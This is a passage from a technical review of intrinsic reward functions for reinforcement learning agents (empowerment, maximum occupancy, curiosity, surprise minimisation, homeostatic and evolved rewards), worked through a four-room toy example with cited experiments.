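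In larger worlds, the horizon also determines which objects matter. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, note that in a uniform, deterministic grid, empowerment grows only with the logarithm of the horizon n, but jumps when something the agent can manipulate comes within reach. Their version is open-loop, meaning the agent commits to a whole sequence of actions without observing what happens along the way. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) allows for feedback and applies the measure to a person affected by a robot, not to the robot itself.

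Klyubin and his co-authors define empowerment by what reaches the agent's sensors, so influence that the agent cannot perceive doesn't count. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) points out that a robot gains no empowerment from pushing a box if its sensors can't register where the box is. Suppose the agent in the four rooms can detect only whether it is in the Hub. Every action from the Hub then produces the same reading, so the Hub's empowerment falls to 0 while the Dock and the Library keep their 1 bit. The agent should then leave the Hub and stay away. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes the choice of sensors explicit with a matrix that selects which parts of the future state the agent tries to control. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) similarly makes empowerment depend on a horizon, a resolution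 and an energy cost.

Klyubin and colleagues call empowerment "universal", meaning that its definition is the same for every agent and scenario. They argue that familiar measures of success also count options, since sugar gives a bacterium more time to move and reproduce, and money gives a person more opportunities. As for motivation, they suggest only that empowerment could guide an organism where it has no more specific drives yet, and that evolution might turn the useful results into specialised drives. Evolution can supply the horizon and sensors, so this proposal doesn't require a uniquely correct choice of either, but a designer who wants a canonical reward still has to choose both.

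### From a balanced pole to larger systems

The standard demonstration uses a cart on a straight track with a pole hinged to its top. A controller pushes the cart left or right, and engineers normally reward it for keeping the pole upright. Klyubin and colleagues replaced that reward with empowerment and gave the controller only the equations of motion, the actuators and the sensors. Empowerment is high when the pole is upright because the pole is unstable there, so small pushes lead to very different positions. In *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues, 2022), agents maximising three-step empowerment accordingly kept the pole close to upright.

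It is impressive that a general formula recovers the engineers' goal, but pole balancing is a favourable case. The system is unstable but controllable, which makes empowerment high and also makes the task interesting to people. The formula would not help someone who wanted the pole to hang safely at rest.

Exact calculation also takes a lot of computation. The usual method, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, repeatedly adjusts the action probabilities until the mutual information stops rising. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) describes it as too slow for a robot that has to act in real time. The number of action sequences also multiplies with every extra step. In *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026) used five actions and a horizon of five, or 3,125 sequences per state. They decided that a horizon of ten, with nearly 9.8 million sequences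 per state, would take too much computation even on a grid of 25 cells.

Larger systems can use an estimate instead. Belikov describes one in which a neural network q learns to guess the action from the states before and after it. The reward is then

r = log q(a | s, s′) − log π(a | s)

where π(a | s) is the probability with which the agent actually takes the action. The agent does well if its actions are hard to predict beforehand and easy to identify afterwards. On average, this reward never exceeds the true empowerment. It equals it only if the guesses are as good as possible and the agent's own action probabilities achieve the channel capacity.

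The estimate changes the agent's behaviour as well as the amount of computation, because the agent now gets credit only for options it uses. To earn the full 1.585 bits in the Hub, it would have to enter the Pit on a third of its visits. With perfect guesses and γ = 0.9, the best policy is to enter the Pit on about one in a thousand visits to the Hub, and otherwise to choose evenly between the two side rooms. In a side room, the agent leaves or stays with equal probability. It therefore spends about a third of its time in the Hub before it falls into the Pit. An agent that receives the exact empowerment of each room spends half its time in the Hub and never falls into the Pit.

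### Causal entropic forces

Physicists use the term entropic force for a push towards conditions that can come about in more ways. A stretched rubber band pulls back partly because its long molecules have many more crumpled arrangements than straight ones. Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, extended this idea from present arrangements to future paths. They define the causal path entropy of a present state X over a time horizon τ as

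S_c(X, τ) = −k_B ∫ Pr(x(t) | x(0)) ln Pr(x(t) | x(0)) Dx(t)

where x(t) is a path that starts at X, k_B is Boltzmann's constant and the integral covers all possible paths. The force points in the direction in which this entropy rises fastest:

F = T_c ∇S_c(X, τ)

The causal temperature T_c sets the strength of the push, so the theory has two free parameters, T_c and τ.

Unlike empowerment, path entropy includes variety that the agent doesn't control. The four rooms have no continuous space in which a force could act, but one can still calculate the entropy of the paths through them if the agent picks its actions at random. Over one step, the entropy is 1.585 bits from the Hub, 1 from the Library and 0.918 from the Dock. Over two steps, one adds the average entropy of the next room. This gives 1 + (1.585 + 1)/2, or 2.29 bits, for the Library and 1.585 + (0.918 + 1 + 0)/3, or 2.22 bits, for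 the Hub. The Library now ranks above the Hub because a third of the Hub's paths lead to the Pit, which adds no further entropy.

Wissner-Gross and Freer simulated the force in four mechanical systems. It pushed a particle in a box to the centre, the point farthest from the walls. Applied only to a cart, it swung up a pole hanging from the cart and kept it upright. The other two systems were modelled on intelligence tests for animals. In one, a disk representing an animal was too large to enter a tube where another disk was trapped, but it knocked a third, smaller disk into the tube, which released the trapped one. In the other, two disks in separate compartments pulled an object within reach by pushing down together on the two ends of a string. Wissner-Gross and Freer believed this was the first time a simple physical process had succeeded at such tests.

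The force requires no goal such as "release the disk", but the results depend heavily on the set-up. The path entropy covers every moving part of the system, including parts that the force does not act on, so a freed disk adds to it directly. For the string test, the experimenters chose masses and drag that made simultaneous pulling much more effective than pulling alone. They also supplied the walls and a source of random noise, and chose which parts to push. Nontrivial behaviour appeared when the force was strong enough to overcome the system's own dynamics and the horizon was long enough for the relevant movement, such as half a swing of the pole. The results show that varied futures can require tool use and cooperation in suitable worlds, but they do not show that seeking varied futures produces such behaviour in general.

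Wissner-Gross and Freer note that the force is zero if the system and its surroundings are both deterministic, or if the dynamics are the same everywhere in space. A short reply, *Comment* (2013), makes a stronger objection. It argues that if time runs in discrete steps and the noise is the same in every state, the path entropy is the same from every starting point, so the force is zero. A relative entropy, which compares the paths with a reference, could produce the reported force, but would depend on a quantity the original paper does not specify. In the four rooms the randomness differs from room to room, so this objection doesn't apply to the numbers above. *Entropically Driven Agents* (2025) describes earlier findings that populations of agents maximising their path entropy form spatial patterns.

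### The maximum occupancy principle

The research group of Rubén Moreno-Bote reverses the usual relation between behaviour and reward. In Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues' account, an agent doesn't move about in order to get food. It gets food in order to keep moving about, and its goal is to occupy as much as possible of the space of future actions and states. They call this the maximum occupancy principle, or MOP. The return from a path is

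R = −Σ γᵗ ln( π(aₜ|sₜ)^α · p(sₜ₊₁|sₜ, aₜ)^β )

so unlikely actions and unlikely transitions earn more. On average, each step contributes α times the entropy of the agent's actions plus β times the entropy of the next state given the action. This reward depends on the agent's own policy, unlike the fixed reward functions of the standard model, and the best policy is usually random to some degree.

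For this principle, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues require that the gain from a path fall smoothly as the path becomes more probable, and that gains add up along the path. They prove that only entropy meets these conditions. This is a significant result for anyone looking for a canonical reward, but it assumes that occupancy is the goal and doesn't determine the values of α, β and γ.

For an agent that picks its three actions with equal probability, with α = β = 1, one step is worth the following in bits:

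| Room | Action entropy | State entropy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub | 1.585 | 0 | 1.585 |
| Dock | 1.585 | 0 | 1.585 |
| Library | 1.585 | 0.333 | 1.918 |
| Pit, with three actions | 1.585 | 0 | 1.585 |
| Pit, with one action | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Library scores highest, at 1.918 bits against 1.585 for the Hub, because its third action, which is useless for control, adds variety here. Empowerment subtracts the uncertainty that remains after an action, such as the outcome of a coin toss, while MOP with a positive β adds it. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues note that a negative β would make MOP approximate empowerment.

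A MOP agent doesn't have to act uniformly, and it looks further ahead than one step. With equal weights, its best policy follows from the equation

V(s) = log₂ Σₐ 2^( H(S′|s, a) + γ Σ p(s′|s, a) V(s′) )

which gives each room a value V in bits. At γ = 0.9, and with only one action in the Pit, the agent spends about 39% of its time in the Library, 33% in the Dock and 27% in the Hub. From the Hub, it enters the Pit about once in 39,000 visits.

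This result depends on counting only one action in the Pit. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues represent death with absorbing states, which an agent can never leave, and give the agent a single action there. This is why MOP agents avoid dying without any explicit reward for survival. But the table of doors gives the Pit three actions that all do the same thing. If all three count, an agent in the Pit can collect 1.585 bits per step forever by choosing among them at random, and the optimal agent goes there on about 22% of its visits to the Hub.

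A small change to the entropy term can remove the preference for open options. A common technique in reinforcement learning uses relative entropy, which compares the agent's action probabilities with those of a default policy, often a uniform one. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues show that when relative entropy is the only objective, the best policy is to act uniformly at random, whether or not there are absorbing states.

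### What the occupancy agents did

The main experiments set β to 0, so only variety of action counted. The first used a grid of four rooms, each with a food source. Every step used a unit of energy, and an agent with none left could no longer move. The MOP agent went through all four rooms, and it visited every location except when the food provided little energy. When its energy ran low, it headed straight for food. An agent rewarded for eating, with enough added randomness to survive about as long, stayed near one food source most of the time.

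In a second grid, a cat chased a mouse that needed to reach a single food source. The MOP mouse lured the cat around an obstacle to clear the way to the food, and it ran clockwise and anticlockwise about equally often. A mouse rewarded only for staying alive ran clockwise in up to 90% of cases. In the cart and pole task, the trial ended if the pole leaned by more than 36 degrees or the cart reached the edge. The MOP agent swung the pole from side to side, which the experimenters describe as dancing. Empowerment and causal entropic forces both hold the pole upright, so the three principles lead to different behaviour on real test problems as well as in the four rooms.

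The principle also works in a system too large for exact calculation. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot with a neural network and no task reward. It learned to stay up, walk and sometimes jump or spin. The only external conditions were that the trial ended if the robot's body touched the ground or rose too high.

Raising β revealed the agent's attraction to randomness. With β = 0.3, a room where actions had no predictable effect attracted or repelled the agent, depending on γ. A more far-sighted agent spent less time in the room because it couldn't reliably get energy there. In another experiment, the agent could open a fence that confined a randomly moving pet. The fence was open about half the time at β = 0 and almost always at β = 1. The experimenters call this a basic form of altruism. But the pet's movements count only as variety in the agent's surroundings,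 and a piece of paper blowing about behind the fence would give the agent the same incentive to open it.

These agents look purposeful mainly because of the constraints placed on them. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues say that internal states, such as energy, and absorbing states are critical for interesting behaviour. In open space without such constraints, their agent walks at random. Kiefer's *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) places MOP in a wider family of theories in which an agent maximises entropy subject to constraints. An animal's body and its need for food can fairly be counted as part of its environment. In a simulation, however, the experimenter decides how much energy a meal provides and what counts as death, and these decisions shape what the agent appears to want.

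### Camping on a toy

Belikov's review concentrates on how these rewards go wrong. Its central example for empowerment is an agent that fixates on a switch with many settings. Suppose someone installs a dial with eight positions in the Dock, along with a button for each position. An agent in the Dock can now bring about nine states in one step, counting the one where it has left for the Hub. The Dock's empowerment rises to log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits, so the agent moves in and never leaves. An agent rewarded with the room's exact empowerment doesn't need to touch the dial, while one rewarded with Belikov's estimate has to keep pressing buttons.

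Belikov calls this "camping on a toy" and considers it a problem for all rewards based on information. The toy can be another person or agent. If one agent sends arbitrary messages and another replies to each in a predictable way, the sender can collect the maximum reward without achieving anything else. An agent that can write in a notebook may fill it with random symbols, and one that can edit an image may turn it into something like noise. With continuous actions, empowerment can become infinite if no noise limits how precisely an observer could recover the action. Larger movements also increase empowerment, so a designer has to limit the range of movement.

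Belikov thinks that changing the agent alone will probably not solve the problem, and suggests changing the environment too. Every action could use energy, and actions could become noisy or unavailable when energy is low. Running down the battery would then reduce empowerment, which gives the agent a reason to leave the toy and recharge. Other agents could help by disturbing the toy or competing for it, but not if they are predictable or if each settles on its own toy. Belikov also suggests measuring empowerment over longer periods, using whole skills instead of single movements. Another option is to add rewards for structure and diversity and subtract a penalty for each action. Each term would need a weight, and Belikov doesn't claim that the combined reward guarantees open-ended behaviour.

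Belikov proposes a predator–prey experiment to test energy limits but hasn't yet run it. Two experiments from Moreno-Bote's group already give some evidence, and it isn't very encouraging. In Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues' grid, the five-step empowerment agent needed food to keep moving. It left its favourite spot in the middle of a room to eat, then alternated between the middle and the food indefinitely, much like the agent that shuttles between the Hub and a side room.

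Mylonas and Moreno-Bote placed two unreliable food sources in opposite corners of their 25-cell grid. Their empowerment agent found one and, because its energy was limited, stayed close to it, while the MOP agent moved between the two about 13 times per thousand steps. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote acknowledge that the comparison is somewhat unfair to empowerment, because the corners are eight moves apart and the empowerment agent could plan only five moves ahead. It might have left with a longer horizon, but they had already ruled that out because it required too much computation.

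## Rewards derived from prediction and learning

Empowerment and the related measures of open options need a model of where each action leads. An agent that enters the four rooms without the table of doors has to learn it first, and another family of proposals derives the reward from that learning. Some reward the agent for encountering events it failed to predict, or for getting better at predicting. Others reward it for keeping its surroundings predictable.

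With all of these rewards, an agent can receive different amounts in the same room depending on what it has already seen. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022) use this dependence on experience to distinguish intrinsic from extrinsic rewards in *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*. The reward function is fixed only if the state includes the agent's knowledge as well as the room it is in.

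### Surprise as a reward

The simplest rule pays the agent for its prediction error, or surprise:

r = −log₂ p(s′ | s, a)

Here p is the probability that the agent's current model gave to the room it reached. An event with a predicted probability of 1/4 gives a reward of 2 bits, and an event the agent was sure of gives no reward. In *Driven by Compression Progress*, Schmidhuber (2008) dates his first system with a reward for prediction error to 1990.

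An agent that knows nothing about the four rooms might expect each of them with probability 1/4, so the first use of any door gives a reward of 2 bits. With practice, eleven of the twelve combinations of room and action become fully predictable and give no reward. Action 3 in the Library, the coin toss between staying and going to the Hub, still gives 1 bit however often the agent tries it. The best long-run policy is therefore to toss the coin whenever possible and to return from the Hub immediately. The agent gets an average of two tosses per visit and then needs one step to come back, so it receives an average of 2 bits every three steps, or 2/3 bit per step.

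Researchers call this the noisy-television problem, because a screen of random static would hold such an agent's attention in the same way. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) reports that the problem appeared soon after the first curious agents, but that prediction error became popular again in 2017. The 2017 version measures error only on inverse-dynamics features, which a network learns by predicting the agent's action from the observations before and after it. Static that the agent cannot influence does not help predict its actions, so the features tend to exclude it. This defence fails if the agent has a remote control, because the static then depends on its actions. The Library's coin toss is a trap of this kind, because the agent triggers it by choosing action 3.

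### Curious agents in 54 environments

Despite this flaw, raw surprise works better in video games than one might expect. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on prediction error alone in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros. and two mazes. They used the game score only to evaluate the agents. They also removed the signal that a game had ended, because it can reveal the goal. In Breakout, for example, a reward of 1 for every step alive is enough to produce a high score. Without this signal, death is just another transition, but the agents still tended to avoid it because dying took them back to the start of the game, which they already predicted well.

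The curious agents scored more than a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games with inverse-dynamics features, and in 70% with the features of a fixed, randomly initialised network. In Breakout, for example, the pattern of remaining bricks becomes more complicated as the ball knocks more of them out, so an agent seeking new patterns also collects points. In other games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, curiosity did not lead to good scores, and a curious agent can do worse than a random one.

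Beating a random agent is a low standard, but a program that never sees the score has no obvious reason to do it so often. Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers are good at guiding players, so new sights lie along the route to success. If so, the agents recovered a goal that people had built into the layout. An environment can supply a reward this way only if a designer has put one there, and nobody designed the four rooms to guide a curious agent towards a goal.

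The formula leaves the experimenters to choose which features the agent has to predict, and the agent's reward depends on that choice. Prediction error on raw pixels, for example, worked badly in every environment, probably because small irrelevant details dominated it. Burda and colleagues also demonstrated the remote-control problem in a maze with a television, where an agent could reward itself without making any progress.

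### Paying for progress

Schmidhuber compares two agents with cameras. One stays in the dark and soon predicts everything it sees. The other sits in front of white noise and never predicts any of it. He regards both as bored, because neither has anything left to learn, and he proposes to reward the learning itself. The agent stores its whole history h and keeps improving a program that compresses it. Whenever the program improves, the reward is the number of bits saved:

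r = L_old(h) − L_new(h)

where L is the length of the compressed history under the old or the new version. Both versions compress the same history, so merely collecting more data earns nothing.

Suppose the agent has used action 1 in the Hub 100 times and action 3 in the Library 100 times. Before it has learned anything, a compressor needs 2 bits to record which of the four rooms came next, or 200 bits for each set of 100. When it learns that action 1 in the Hub always leads to the Dock, the first set shrinks to almost nothing and the agent gets a reward of about 200 bits. When it learns that action 3 in the Library leads to the Hub or the Library with equal probability, the second set shrinks to 100 bits and the agent gets a reward of 100. After that, action 3 in the Library gives no more reward, because no compressor can predict its outcome any better.

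Information gain puts the same idea in terms of beliefs. The agent gives each hypothesis ν about its environment a weight w(ν) and updates it to w′(ν) after an observation. The reward is the distance between the two sets of weights, measured by relative entropy:

r = Σ_ν w′(ν) log₂ ( w′(ν) / w(ν) )

The difference from surprise is easy to calculate for the coin toss. Suppose the agent knows that action 3 leads to either the Hub or the Library. It starts by treating every probability of reaching the Hub, from 0 to 1, as equally likely, and then sees each outcome equally often.

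| Tosses seen so far | Surprise of the next toss (bits) | Expected information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.279 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.058 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.007 |

If every hypothesis predicts a single definite outcome, surprise and information gain are equal. For example, if the hypotheses that predicted the observed outcome held half of the total weight, the agent eliminates the rest, doubles the weights of those that remain, and receives a reward of 1 bit under either measure. The two measures differ only when the environment contains real randomness.

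Laurent Orseau used this idea to remove the external reward from AIXI. The agents in his *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011) keep AIXI's weighted mixture of programs but maximise how much they learn about which program describes their world. The first versions suited deterministic worlds, where surprise is an adequate measure of learning. In 2013, Orseau, Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter extended the approach to worlds with randomness by using information gain, so the agent no longer gets stuck observing noise. The total information such an agent can expect to gain over its lifetime is at most its initial uncertainty about the world. If that uncertainty is finite, the expected sum of rewards is finite even without a discount factor, but without discounting the agent has no reason to learn something today if it could learn it equally well tomorrow.

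This is probably the strongest candidate so far for a goal that needs no task. The designer still has to choose the initial weights, but anyone who predicts with AIXI's mixture has to do that anyway. However, once the agent knows the four rooms, every action gives a reward of 0 and all 81 policies are equally good, just as they are under a reward of 1 everywhere. A richer world would take longer to learn, but the agent would still have no goal after learning everything it could.

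An agent rewarded for learning may also trap itself to gain information. Suppose the agent knows the whole table except the row for the Pit, and expects each of the Pit's actions to lead to one definite room, with all four equally likely. Each action is then worth 2 bits, and nothing else in the building is worth anything. The agent jumps in, collects 6 bits in three steps and finds that it can never leave. *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (Schmidhuber, 2007) explicitly sets aside the possibility that curiosity may "kill the cat".

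Calculating exact information gain takes far too much computation in large environments, so practical systems estimate it. A common method trains several models and rewards the agent where their predictions disagree. The models all eventually give heads a probability of 1/2, so their disagreement disappears even though each coin flip remains surprising.

Measures of learning can still count noise as learning if the learner is badly designed. Suppose the agent estimates the chance that the coin sends it to the Hub, and after each toss moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards the result. When the estimate is near 0.5, each toss shifts it by about 0.05, so a reward for changes in the estimate continues indefinitely. If the agent instead moves its estimate 1/n of the way after the nth toss, the hundredth toss shifts it by only about 0.005.

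In *Adapting Behavior via Intrinsic Reward*, Linke, Ady and colleagues (2019) tested this in a setting with a single state, where each action gave one sample from its own source of numbers. They varied how noisy the sources were and how fast they drifted, so that some were easy to predict and others impossible to learn. Of the 14 intrinsic rewards they compared, simple ones based on the amount of learning were the most reliable, provided that each learner learned faster when it could make progress and slower when it couldn't. The reward therefore depends partly on the learner, so two agents with different learning rules would receive different rewards in the same environment with the same history.

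### Minimising surprise

Neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle turns the sign around. According to the principle, any self-organising system at equilibrium with its environment must minimise its free energy, which is an upper limit on its surprise. For an observation o, and beliefs q about its hidden causes, the free energy is

F = −log p(o) + D(q ‖ p(causes | o))

The free energy F is the sum of the surprise and the relative entropy between the system's beliefs and the best possible ones. The relative entropy is never negative, so F is never less than the surprise. The system can lower F by improving its beliefs, which corresponds to perception, or by acting so that it observes what it expects. Friston's theory of how organisms do both is called active inference.

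Chen considered basing a universal definition of intelligence on this principle. External rewards make comparison unfair, because a child who dislikes marshmallows will do badly in an experiment that uses them as the reward. If all intelligent agents had the same internal reward, such as a reward for low surprise, one could compare how well they obtain it. He rejected the idea for two reasons. The first is that nobody can measure how much internal reward a person receives, so people and machines can't be compared this way. The second is the dark-room problem, the counterpart of the noisy television. An organism that wanted only to avoid surprise should find a dark, silent room and stay there, but organisms don't do this.

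Three of the four rooms are dark rooms. Suppose the reward is log₂ p(s), where p(s) is the share of its time that the agent has spent in room s. An agent that alternates between the Hub and the Dock gets a reward of −1 bit per step, because it spends half its time in each. An agent that stays in one room eventually gets a reward close to 0 per step, and it can do this equally well in the Dock, the Library or the Pit, so the environment narrows the choice to these three rooms but doesn't determine which one.

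Making a few of the agent's actions random breaks the tie. If one action in ten is random, an agent that tries to stay in the Dock leaves by accident about once in 30 steps, and one that tries to stay in the Library leaves once in 20. Random actions make no difference in the Pit, because once the agent is there, nothing it does has any effect. The Pit therefore becomes the only optimal place to stay, however small the fraction of random actions.

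*SMiRL* (Berseth, Geng and colleagues, 2019) is the most direct test of surprise minimisation in artificial agents. Its agent estimates the distribution of the states it has visited in the current episode, and its reward is the logarithm of the probability this estimate assigns to the next state. The policy also receives the estimate as an input, so the agent can plan for how the estimate will change and may accept early surprises if they lead to more predictable states.

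They admit that in a static environment the agent may trivially find a policy with little surprise, as it does in the four rooms. But they argue that realistic environments are unstable, so an agent has to work to keep things predictable. In one example, a robot outdoors faces constantly changing weather until it builds a shelter. The shelter is a kind of dark room, but the robot needs skill to build it.

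The eight test environments were Tetris, two scenarios from the shooting game Doom, a maze with pursuing enemies and four tasks in which a simulated humanoid had to stay upright. In one of these tasks, the humanoid stood on a treadmill, a small platform moving backwards at 1 metre per second. In Tetris and Doom, the experimenters compared the surprise minimiser with two novelty-seeking methods and with an agent trained on the true reward, and averaged the results over six runs. Berseth and colleagues report that the surprise minimiser learned to play Tetris, avoid damage in Doom, escape the enemies in the maze and keep the humanoid from falling without a task reward. Adding its reward to the task reward also made learning faster.

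These results, like those of the curiosity experiment, depended on the choice of environment. Novelty seekers did well in games where only players who make progress see new things, while surprise minimisers did well in games where failure leads to surprising events. Berseth and colleagues deliberately chose unstable environments. Each principle recovers the designers' goal when the environment suits it, but because the two principles are opposites, neither can do so in every environment.

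### Prior preferences

The standard reply to the dark-room problem is that surprise depends on what the agent expects. Friston, Christopher Thornton and Andy Clark made this point in a 2012 dialogue about the problem. An animal whose model of the world includes eating, moving and seeing daylight would be very surprised to find itself in a dark room for a week. In active inference, these built-in expectations are called prior preferences. They form a probability distribution P over observations, and the agent chooses the plan with the highest value of

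expected information gain + expected log₂ P(o)

The first term makes the agent explore, and the second draws it to observations it prefers. Together they deal with both problems, because a source of pure noise gives no information and a dark room has a low probability under P.

But someone has to supply P. If P gives the Dock a probability of 0.4 and each of the other rooms 0.2, the logarithms are −1.32 and −2.32, so a step that ends in the Dock is worth exactly 1 more than any other step. This is the original Dock reward minus a constant, which doesn't affect the choice of policy here. Swapping the probabilities of the Dock and the Pit makes the same agent seek the Pit. For any reward function R on the four rooms, making P(s) proportional to 2 to the power R(s) gives preferences that reproduce R. Once the agent has learned its environment, the information term is 0 and the agent behaves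 exactly like an ordinary one with reward R.

The preferences matter even more while the agent is still learning. Doubling a reward function normally doesn't change the agent's behavior, but in this formula it doubles the value of being in the Dock relative to one bit of information. The designer therefore also has to decide how much the agent should give up to learn.

The free energy principle is therefore a problematic source of rewards however the agent gets its expectations. If the agent learns them from its own experience, as in the experiments with Tetris and Doom, it will still be attracted to a dark room wherever one exists. If they are fixed in advance, they are a specified goal written as probabilities. Berseth and colleagues draw a similar distinction between their method and others inspired by Friston, which encode a prior over desired observations.

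An animal's preferences arguably come from its body and ancestry, not from a designer. Chen mentions the hypothesis that humans evolved to leave dark rooms because doing so helped them survive, though he considers it uncertain. If it is right, survival explains the goal, and surprise is the measure the brain uses to track it. An artificial agent has no such ancestry unless someone provides a substitute. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that active inference and rewards for learning progress make the standards of success less rigid, but concludes that norms arising from an agent's own organisation have not yet been achieved.

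### Curiosity as preparation

Schmidhuber presented curiosity as an addition to an agent's other goals. In his 2007 account, the total reward combines an external part, such as a penalty for bumping into a wall, with an internal part for learning. External rewards are rare, so in the meantime the agent should find out how the world works, hoping that "this knowledge will later be useful to gain external rewards".

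A sufficiently powerful reward maximiser such as AIXI would explore whenever exploring helped, so it would not need a separate reward for curiosity. Schmidhuber agrees that such agents would discover the uses of curiosity for themselves, but he argues that real agents have limited computing power and may wait a long time for their first external reward. Building curiosity in saves them from having to discover its value. On this view, a reward for learning is a shortcut that is useful for many goals, but whether it helps in a particular case depends on the world and the goals.

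Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) take much the same view in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, the largest recent comparison of intrinsic rewards. They suggest that the main function of intrinsic motivation is to build a world model that helps with later tasks. They tested 24 intrinsic rewards in the same learning system, which trains its policy largely on imagined experience from its world model. The agents explored 25 simulated movement tasks for a million steps each, and the survival and crafting game Craftax for five million. Task rewards influenced neither the exploration nor the world model at this stage.

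As a group, rewards for prediction error, uncertainty and learning progress produced the most useful models, ahead of rewards for visiting varied states and rewards for control. Many of the resulting agents matched an agent trained on the task itself in the movement tasks, but in Craftax the best reached only 51% of such an agent's performance.

The experimenters then kept the models, discarded the policies and trained the agents on Craftax with its real reward for 500,000 steps. The best agent scored 15.8, while one that started from scratch scored 5.9. The latter would have needed about 3.1 million steps to catch up. The best agent's intrinsic reward, Never Give Up, multiplies how much a state differs from those the agent has seen recently by how unfamiliar it is compared with everything the agent has ever seen.

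More elaborate measures often did no better than simple ones. Across nine settings, plain prediction error gave an average gain of 17.7%, while a well-known version with specially learned features gave 12.8%. Simple disagreement among several models gave 19.8%, and a more complex estimate of information gain gave 10.7%. These results don't help to identify a canonical reward, because a theoretically purer measure of learning was not more useful. Keller and colleagues also found that no single reward was best across environments, kinds of observation and types of world model. Even the ranking of the families depends on the tasks people chose, such as walking, running and crafting, and different tasks might have favoured a different kind of curiosity.

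## Rewards derived from survival and selection

Animals find food and warmth rewarding, although no one designed their reward functions or chose the tasks that shaped them. The usual explanation is natural selection. Animals whose rewards led them to eat, keep warm and raise young left more descendants, who inherited those rewards. If selection can produce reward functions in this way, an environment can apparently supply one without a designer.

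Applying this argument to the four rooms requires facts that the table of doors doesn't contain. Suppose that only the Dock has food, that agents die if they go without it for long, and that survivors pass their reward functions on to their offspring. If equal numbers of agents seek the Dock, the Library and the Pit at the start, then after a generation every living agent seeks the Dock, although nobody chose that room as the goal. If the food were in the Pit instead, only Pit-seekers would survive.

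### Needs and set points

Hunger is a good place to start because it has a measurable need behind it. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, describe an animal's internal condition as a list of numbers H, one for each quantity the body regulates, such as temperature or blood glucose. Each quantity has an ideal value, its set point, and H* is the list of set points. The drive is a measure of how far the body is from them:

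D(H) = ( Σᵢ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ )^(1/m)

where n and m are free parameters. The reward for an action is the fall in drive from the old condition H to the new one H′:

r = D(H) − D(H′)

Suppose the agent in the four rooms has a single internal quantity, energy, with a set point of 5, and that n and m are both 1. Each step that ends in the Dock adds 1 unit of energy, and each step that ends elsewhere uses 1. An agent that enters the Dock with 2 units gets a reward of 1 for each of its first three steps there. The next step takes it to 6 units, past the set point, and gives a reward of −1. So the reward for a step in the Dock depends on how much energy the agent already has.

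Keramati and Gutkin prove that with a discount factor below 1, maximising these rewards is the same as minimising the discounted deviations from the set points. In discrete steps, the proof is a rearrangement of the sum:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The agent can't change D₀, its drive at the start, so it does best by keeping the later drives small. Without discounting, the rewards up to step T add up to D₀ − D_T, which depends only on the first and last drives. An agent could then nearly starve along the way and still get the same total by eating at the end. This is a reason to discount, which the doors alone did not give, but it doesn't determine γ, because the proof works for any value below 1.

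The theory also explains how animals prepare for needs that haven't arisen yet. In one experiment that Keramati and Gutkin discuss, animals received a distinctive cue each day, followed by an injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days, the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the animals got the cue without the ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent learned to respond to the cue because doing so reduced the total deviation, whereas a simple thermostat would do nothing until the temperature had changed.

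But the formula takes the set points as given. If the energy set point is 0 instead of 5, the agent earns its rewards by staying away from the Dock until its energy runs out, and the proof still holds. According to *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning*, Keramati and Gutkin appealed to active inference to justify the existence of a desired internal state. They also note that the drive can be read as surprise, −ln p(H), which turns the set points into prior preferences, but those also have to come from somewhere. Selection supplies them for animals, because lineages that sought starvation left no descendants, while an engineer chooses them for a robot.

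Even in animals, the reward can differ from what the animal needs. An animal cannot wait for digestion to find out how much a meal has helped, so in Keramati and Gutkin's account it estimates this from taste. Very tasty food can then lead to overeating. Selection can only shape rewards based on signals available to the animal, and the reward that serves the animal best may not directly measure what it needs.

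### Searching for the fittest reward

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned the biological argument into a search problem. They start with a learning agent A, a set R_A of reward functions it could use, a probability distribution over environments, and a fitness function F that scores the agent's entire life. The optimal reward function is

r* = arg max over r in R_A of E[F(h)]

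where h is the history that results when the agent learns with reward r in an environment drawn from the distribution. The agent never sees F, and learns only from r.

Their main experiment used a 6×6 grid with walls, food in one corner and water in another. The corners changed from one agent's life to the next but stayed fixed within each life of 75,000 steps. An agent's fitness rose by 1 for each step on which it was not hungry. Drinking added nothing to its fitness, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions based on hunger and thirst, and this one did best:

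| Agent's condition | Fitness gained | Best reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |

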